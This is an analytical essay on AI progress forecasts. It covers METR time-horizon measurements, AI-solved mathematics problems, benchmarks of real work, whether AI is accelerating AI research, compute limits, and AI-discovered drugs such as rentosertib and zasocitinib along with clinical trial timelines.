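Physical tasks are late even in the first column, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. In 2016, AI100 gave a good reason for the delay, though it didn't apply that reasoning consistently. Deep learning needs large sets of examples, which are much harder to collect for robots than for images or text. Trial and error is also riskier for a robot, which can break itself or hurt someone, as the developers of self-driving cars found.

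Selection could still exaggerate the pattern, because people remember the boldest forecasts about cars. Carmakers had promised fleets of fully self-driving cars by 2021, but the American trade group CTA found that drivers were still in their seats and responsible for their vehicles that year. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* points out, however, that Honda had set realistic targets, and that in 2017 the consultants McKinsey & Company predicted only that cars able to drive themselves under limited conditions would probably appear within five years. By the end of 2020, Waymo was offering the public such rides in parts of Phoenix. Someone who read only the McKinsey and Honda forecasts would conclude that the industry predicted self-driving cars rather well.

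On mental work, by contrast, people tend to retell the failed forecasts of skeptics whom AI later proved wrong, but some forecasts were much too fast, such as Musk's for 2025. The LEAP forecasts above made news because AI overtook them. Most of the panel's other forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived, and some may turn out to be too high.

Judging forecasts before all their dates have passed also introduces a bias. If robots began to operate without surgeons next year, the 2016 survey's date of 2053 would already be known to be too late, but it will take another 27 years to establish that the date was too early. So far, the only errors we can see in forecasts for distant years are those where the development came sooner than expected. Forecasts for near dates more often show the opposite error, since a forecast that a car would arrive by 2020 could be judged wrong as soon as that year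 ended. The boldest forecasts about cars had near dates and those about mathematics had distant ones, so some of the difference between the two fields would appear even if forecasters were equally bad at both.

Selection explains less when the same people made both kinds of forecast at the same time. The researchers of 2016 expected robots to fold laundry nearly forty years before AI could do original mathematics, and got the order wrong. AI100's panel expected self-driving cars to transform cities while creative expression stayed mostly human. The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, which, like a fleet of cars, has to be built and deployed. Laundry and mathematics are extreme examples from a longer list, so the typical error is smaller, but the direction of the error is probably real.

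That is a reason to expect desk work to change sooner than the middle view implies, and homes and roads to change later than enthusiasts hope. It also makes AGI more likely to arrive before the expert panel's median date, but how much more likely is unclear because the panel has already raised some of its forecasts. The 2016 panel's experience with cars is a warning against overcorrecting. Self-driving cars went from failing a desert race in 2004 to driving on city streets in 2012, which convinced able people that the rest would come just as quickly. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 could mislead forecasters in the same way if the remaining mental work, such as running a project for months, is much harder to practice and check than a proof.

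## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work and to AI research

By late 2026, AI was very good at work that a computer can check, such as proofs and self-contained programming tasks. The three main views disagree about how well this skill will carry over to work that is harder to check, which includes most jobs and much of AI research. The short-timeline view is probably right if the skill carries over quickly, but if that happens slowly, AI could keep proving theorems for years while remaining bad at jobs like managing an office.

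### How METR measures the length of task AI can do

METR's time horizons are the most quoted evidence of how fast AI is improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates them. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50-percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

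A time horizon measures how hard a task AI can do, not how long AI can work unattended. It also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR had to warn readers that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year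 and go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year by about the middle of 2028.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

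A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth on METR's chart was therefore easier to achieve than the growth since then.

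### What the mathematical results add

The results in mathematics are harder to dismiss, because nobody designed the problems as tests for AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, which is a fair guide to how much mathematicians care about it.

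OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists another result, a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture says, roughly, that polynomial formulas that can be reversed near every point can be reversed everywhere by other polynomial formulas. Terence Tao observed that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

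By Djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems and a quarter of people's over the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which reward tireless searching.

When OpenAI announced solutions to ten math problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't mentioned how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. AI is a reliable mathematician if the answer was ten and an erratic one if it was a thousand, although at that price even an erratic one is very useful.

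### Ordinary work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent in November 2026.

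The sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is the best evidence that the gains are not confined to tests. But a client who received ten projects from Fable would still have to inspect all ten to find the four that were good enough. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21 percent, so the latest figure would be about half as high without Fable. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because they start with a written brief and end with a finished product.

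The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the marks. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65 percent. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

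Those two findings are compatible. A research plan can meet four fifths of the marking criteria and still be useless if the fifth it fails covers the choice of question. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but only on one task, analyzing a data center.

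Epoch is a small organization with high standards, so a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the work. The 17-point gap between the two leading models is more informative than the pass mark, because the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The benchmarks therefore barely captured whatever separated the models on real tasks.

Even the best AI models are not fully reliable on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. For comparison, a system that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors,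 gets five answers in a row right 86 percent of the time. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Someone or something has to grade each attempt. A computer that takes one second per attempt can grade 10,000 in under three hours. An expert who needs half an hour for each would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. If the attempt is a choice of research direction, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

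A reliable check is just as valuable after training. Suppose AI finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 percent, and a proof checker will identify it. But if AI writes one excellent business plan in a thousand, someone has to read many bad ones to find it. Large teams of agents are therefore much more useful in mathematics than in management.

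Most benchmarks have the same bias because they consist of tasks that a computer can mark. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be too untidy for a company to use.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who has argued that a "growing chasm" separates checkable from open-ended work, said he wasn't surprised.

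But judgment is improving too. A year ago METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Results on the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tasks are also poor but improving quickly. People who expect slow change tend to cite the poor results, while people who expect AGI soon cite the improvement. The improvement is better evidence against a permanent barrier, though it can't show how long the remaining progress will take.

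### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The case for a timeline of a few years depends most on METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public version of this finding rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

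Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear. METR also saw stronger evidence, which Anthropic redacted, but says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". A larger problem is that benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks. The index could rise twice as fast while AI's judgment improved no faster than before.

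Faster progress in AI does not necessarily mean that AI is helping with the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability compared with their trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Reasoning models were a single advance, and their effect on the pace could fade once companies have exploited it.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-average score to more computing power and organizational investment. On November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building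 its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, and a large contribution from AI might only keep it steady. He may also have been talking about newer models than the October report covered. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company's leaders have reasons to sound impressive.

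OpenAI has published the most about its own staff's use of AI. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

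Its November figures, summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), show quick progress from a low base. Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help rose as follows.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

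Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so the models may have improved less than the table suggests. The average hides big differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop", but people can apparently have that complaint and still find the agents worth several colleagues.

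OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time at research tasks that take a person two to four hours, while in METR's tests agents succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person about a week. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to a task, and a researcher who knows the project would finish sooner, so a task counted as two hours at OpenAI may count as many more by METR's method.

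Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far too large for such explanations to account for. His figures imply that AI can complete tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google with 80 percent success, while the same models' benchmark scores imply six to seven hours. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required.

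The comparison is a useful correction, but an 80 percent threshold exaggerates the difference. Benchmark designers remove tasks that are impossible as described, but managers routinely assign them. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect system can't complete more than 80 percent of delegated tasks, whatever their length. Naam discusses this objection.

### Evidence from outside the companies

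In August 2026 METR checked the public record in several fields for changes of pace that might show AI speeding up research. The discovery of security flaws had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had sped up too. But METR found no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms, the part of the record closest to AI research. For instance, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no recent change in pace.

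METR calls this a puzzle, since AI systems have set individual records on such problems. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and they may also be spending far more on finding security flaws than on chess programs. Secrecy would explain why the public record is flat even though METR measured a fast pace at Anthropic, but outsiders would then have to rely on what a few companies say about themselves.

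Experiments can avoid that problem. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The gain over working without AI could be much larger, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic. The task was also easy to check, because a script's running time can be measured directly.

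The expert panel expected slow progress in hard programming, which is one part of AI research. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a difficult programming benchmark to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. It solved 5 of the 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved 3, so the gain was smaller than the percentage suggests. Even so, AI reached that score years before the experts expected, in the kind of work it learns fastest.

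### How far computing power can grow

Even an excellent automated researcher needs chips to run on and to test its ideas. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The slowdown makes progress depend more on better algorithms. Suppose a company's training chips grow in line with sales, and better algorithms triple what each chip achieves every year. Effective compute would grow 18-fold a year (6 × 3) at the 2023 pace, but only 7.5-fold (2.5 × 3) at the current pace. Algorithms would have to improve 7.2-fold a year instead of threefold to restore the old rate. A great deal of help from AI could therefore go into replacing growth that used to come from buying chips.

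Chips for running agents have been less of a constraint. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) attributes the increase largely to newer hardware, and Epoch expects the pace to slow. Data center power capacity grows much more slowly. The median LEAP expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, about 17 percent a year. AI computing can grow faster than that only if AI takes a larger share of data center capacity or gets more computation from each watt. Both have been happening, so these limits are more likely to slow progress in the next few years than to stop it.

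### Findings that would favor each view

Several of these measurements will be repeated before 2030, and the views imply different results.

| What to watch | Short-timeline view | Middle view | Slow-adoption view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Keeps accelerating, at several companies | Stays somewhat above the old rate | May be fast, but mostly on checkable tasks |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028 | Chooses good research directions by itself | Completes long projects that people choose | Needs so much checking that people remain the bottleneck |
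| Epoch's own tasks | Meets the employee standard on most by 2028 | Meets it on some by 2028 | Scores well, but staff still redo the important parts |
| Agents' success inside companies | Catches up with METR's horizons | Rises steadily but stays behind | Falls further behind |

The middle column will be the hardest to confirm, because two years of moderate progress would fit a forecast of AGI in 2035 as well as one in 2050. Good results in the first column would be strong evidence against the middle view but much weaker evidence against the slow-adoption view, whose supporters expect AI to keep getting more capable and think most of the delay will come in putting it to use. Stronger evidence against their view would be a company that handed whole departments to AI within a year or two and did better as a result.

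Repeating METR's randomized experiment would be especially informative if participants had to choose a research direction and if, a year later, judges rated the results without knowing which model had helped produce them. Anthropic could also publish the evidence it redacted once that evidence would no longer help competitors. Based on current measurements, rapid improvement on office work that can be checked is very likely, but the date when an AI will be able to do research without human help remains uncertain by many years.

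## New drugs

AI has sped up the parts of drug development that a laboratory can check quickly. A chemist can find out within days whether a molecule sticks to a protein, but finding out whether it makes patients better takes years. As of autumn 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug discovered with AI for sale in America, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

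### From target to pharmacy

A new drug usually starts with a *target*, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for another molecule that changes what the target does, and adjust it until it is potent and reasonably safe. The best version becomes the *candidate*. Researchers give it to animals to check for poisonous effects and choose a first dose for people. Three phases of human trials follow, and then a regulator reviews the results. These are the FDA's typical figures for the trials.

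| Phase | People | Main question | Time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Of 1,000 drug candidates that enter phase 1, about 700 reach phase 2, 231 reach phase 3, and 58 to 69 (6 or 7 percent) get through all three. The regulator may still reject some of those. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, gives a slightly higher approval rate of 7.9 percent. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5 percent get through all three phases.

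The first of these reviews puts the median time in trials at 8.3 years, and the total time from target to market at 10 to 15 years. The trials take longer than the table suggests because companies also need time between phases to analyze results, raise money and prepare the next trial. Estimates of the average cost of a new drug range from $879 million to $2.6 billion, and the higher figures generally include the cost of failed candidates.

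### What AI has sped up

Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drug targets and molecules, reports in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) that it reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Traditional methods take 2.5 to 4 years according to the company, and four to five years according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Benny and colleagues, 2026) estimates that across the industry AI shortens the search for targets and first promising molecules by 30 to 70 percent. It also finds that the chance of approval has stayed at about 8 to 12 percent, much the same as for other drugs.

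Some of the quoted times omit part of the work. In an early demonstration, an AI system designed molecules to block a protein called DDR1, and the best of them gave good results in mice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics objected to the timeline, which excluded the months spent developing the model, and to the system's heavy reliance on what chemists already knew about the protein. A team working on an unfamiliar target might save less time.

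AI has made little difference to the pace of human trials. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes what Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters: "You're moving with the speed of traffic." AI also has much less data to learn from at this stage. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has predicted more than 214 million structures, but Khairil and colleagues point out that it is still poor at predicting how proteins move and how drug-like molecules affect them. Predicting what a molecule will do in a whole patient over a year is far harder.

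### Faster discovery compared with better odds

Suppose the world's drug companies send 1,000 candidates into phase 1 every year and about 64 of them win approval. A successful project spends five years on discovery, six months on the remaining animal tests, and eight and a half years on trials and review, so one that starts in January 2027 will reach patients at the beginning of 2041.

AI could cut discovery to 18 months for all projects that start from January 2027, and the first of the resulting drugs would reach patients in mid-2037. It could instead double the phase 2 pass rate, from 33 to 66 percent, by choosing targets that matter more to the disease. The table counts all approvals from the start of 2027.

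| Change from January 2027 | Approvals by the end of 2036 | Approvals by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 1,280 |
| Discovery takes 18 months in new projects | 640 | 1,504 |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles in new projects | 640 | 1,664 |
| Both of these | 640 | 2,112 |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles at once, even for drugs already in trials | 1,024 | 2,304 |

Faster discovery produces a single burst of extra drugs. From mid-2037 to the end of 2040, drugs from the new, fast projects arrive alongside those from the old, slow ones, which adds 224 approvals (3.5 years × 64 a year). After that, approvals fall back to 64 a year. Doubling the pass rate has no effect until 2041, but then gives 128 approvals every year. The last row is based on the assumption that phase 3 and review take four years, so approvals double from 2031.

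The example is too pessimistic about 2036 in one respect, because companies began using AI for discovery several years ago and some of the faster projects are already in trials. If discovery took 18 months, the same staff could also produce more than three times as many candidates, but somebody would have to pay for the extra trials and find the volunteers. Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* similarly argues that choosing candidates was never the main obstacle.

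The outcome in the last row is the most attractive and the least likely. Most drugs now in trials aim at targets that people chose years ago, and if the target is wrong, better chemistry won't help. AI might rescue some of these drugs by picking out the patients most likely to respond.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can both choose a drug's target and design the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it. Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with research papers and patents, and ranked the protein TNIK first among the possible targets of its type. A second AI system generated the molecule. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical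 and clinical models*, reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months.

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The main aim was to test safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 milliliters in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on the placebo.

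Those averages are very uncertain because each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 milliliters for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 milliliters for the drug's advantage over placebo, so the trial doesn't rule out that rentosertib has no benefit. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the side effects that most often made patients stop taking it.

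The results for the other doses are another reason for caution. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reports that neither group improved meaningfully, even though one took 30 mg twice a day, the same daily total as the best group's 60 mg. A single large dose may work better than two small ones, or the best group may have been partly lucky.

Insilico skipped the larger phase 2b trial and went straight to phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centers will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, which should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the earlier trial. Insilico expects results by December 2029 and hopes for approval in September 2030. It identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so even if everything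 goes well, the drug will have taken almost eleven years, which is within the usual range but near its fast end.

### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-discovered"

The first approval that newspapers credit to AI will probably come sooner, for zasocitinib, which only partly deserves to be called an AI drug. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, and it blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. In two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants, 69 to 71 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo.

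A third trial, of 606 adults, compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent of those on deucravacitinib, as Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*. The FDA is giving the application a faster "priority" review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

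The American start-up Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib and took it through phase 2 before the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion in a deal struck in December 2022. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations. Reuters ran the headline *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025), and an interview in Dermatology Times partly credits the drug's "AI design features" for how strongly it binds. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

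Tummino's modesty is convincing because his company would gain publicity from the "AI-discovered" label. Chemists have used simulations for decades, and nobody has agreed how much machine learning a project needs before the drug counts as AI-discovered. AI also didn't find the target, TYK2. Many companies were developing drugs against it, and the first reached the market in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. Zasocitinib clearly beat that drug, which is good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target. Only a drug like rentosertib can show whether AI can find a new target that matters in patients.

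Generate Biomedicines' GB-0895, an antibody injection for severe asthma, is also in phase 3. The company used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer, so patients need a shot only every six months. The main results of the drug's two phase 3 trials, each planned to include 786 people, should come in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Failures, and the success rates so far

One of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials was DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that the British company Exscientia helped discover. Its developers dropped it after phase 1 even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cautions that companies often abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so the decision may not reflect the quality of the molecule.

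Other failures are more informative. In 2024 Recursion, which later bought Exscientia, reported that its drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels was safe but showed little sign of working. The company's shares fell by more than a tenth, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, never got beyond an early trial.

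The most widely cited success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis of 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes the results.

| | Succeeded | Rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

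The phase 1 rate looks better than the FDA's 70 percent, but 70 percent is still just inside the range (a standard calculation from the counts). The phase 2 rate could be double the usual one, or less than half of it. If the true rate were 66 percent, four or fewer successes in ten would still happen about 8 percent of the time, so these results don't rule out the large improvement in the worked example, but they aren't evidence that it has happened.

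If the pattern of good phase 1 results and ordinary phase 2 results is real, it could be explained by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule, which depends partly on its chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether the target matters in the disease. The review of cancer drug discovery cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are already less likely. The high phase 1 success rate may therefore reflect a cautious choice of projects as much as better design.

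### Forecasts for 2040, and the end of disease

In late summer 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | About the same | 45% |
| Public | About the same | 15% |

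Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts put the share in 2040 at 10 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 50 percent or more. Superforecasters as a group saw a 25 percent chance that it would be above 70 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI-discovered drug. Some panelists with high forecasts assumed a broad definition and expected AI to be a standard tool in every laboratory by 2040. One with a low forecast asked whether older statistical methods would count. Another wrote that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started phase 3, although zasocitinib was already in phase 3 at the time. If the institute counts zasocitinib, the 5 percent forecast for 2030 will be much easier to meet. Some analysts think the drug could eventually earn $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for other diseases.

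The forecast also measures a share of revenue, which is narrower than medical progress. A few drugs usually earn most of the money, so one very successful pill could raise the share, while ten cures for rare diseases might barely change it. If every company used AI, the share could approach 100 percent without patients getting more new medicines than they do now. The 25 percent forecast is reasonable on a fairly broad definition, and the superforecasters' 45 percent is plausible if AI becomes routine soon. If trials and review take eight and a half years, a drug has to enter phase 1 by about mid-2032 to be approved by the end of 2040. Most of the projects that will determine the result are therefore under way or will start in the next few years.

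Hassabis hopes for far more. In April 2025 he told the American television program *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Large drug companies take his company, Isomorphic Labs, seriously. Dubach reports in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that Novartis doubled the number of projects in its partnership with Isomorphic in February 2025, and that Johnson & Johnson announced a deal with the company in January 2026. These deals are evidence that chemists like the molecules, but they come years before anyone knows whether patients benefit.

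At the usual pace, a drug has to enter trials by about the middle of 2027 to reach patients in 2035. Nearly all the drugs that could meet that date are therefore already candidates, and most of them will fail. Ending all disease by then would require much better drugs and much shorter trials at almost the same time. Even Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in 5 to 10 years starts from the arrival of powerful AI, which hasn't happened yet. Hassabis's date is very unlikely to be right, though AI could find cures by 2035 that patients receive in the 2040s.

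### Could trials be shorter?

Insilico's timetable for rentosertib shows where the time in a phase 3 trial goes.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling patients (September 2026 to November 2028) | 26 |
| Treating the last patient for a year | 12 |
| Analyzing the results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Regulator's review | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

AI could plausibly shorten every step except the year of treatment. Enrollment takes more than half of the time, so software that searches hospital records for suitable patients might save the most. Enrolling patients twice as fast would save 13 months, while writing the application instantly would save only three.

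Regulators can shorten the later steps. The FDA has started two trials that report their results to it in real time, and planned a wider pilot for summer 2026, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026). This could reduce the wait between the end of a trial and a decision, and perhaps the gaps between phases. Some of LEAP's panelists also pointed to emergency authorizations. Covid vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, but few diseases allow trials that fast. The vaccine makers quickly recruited tens of thousands of volunteers, and so many people were catching the virus that the results came within months.

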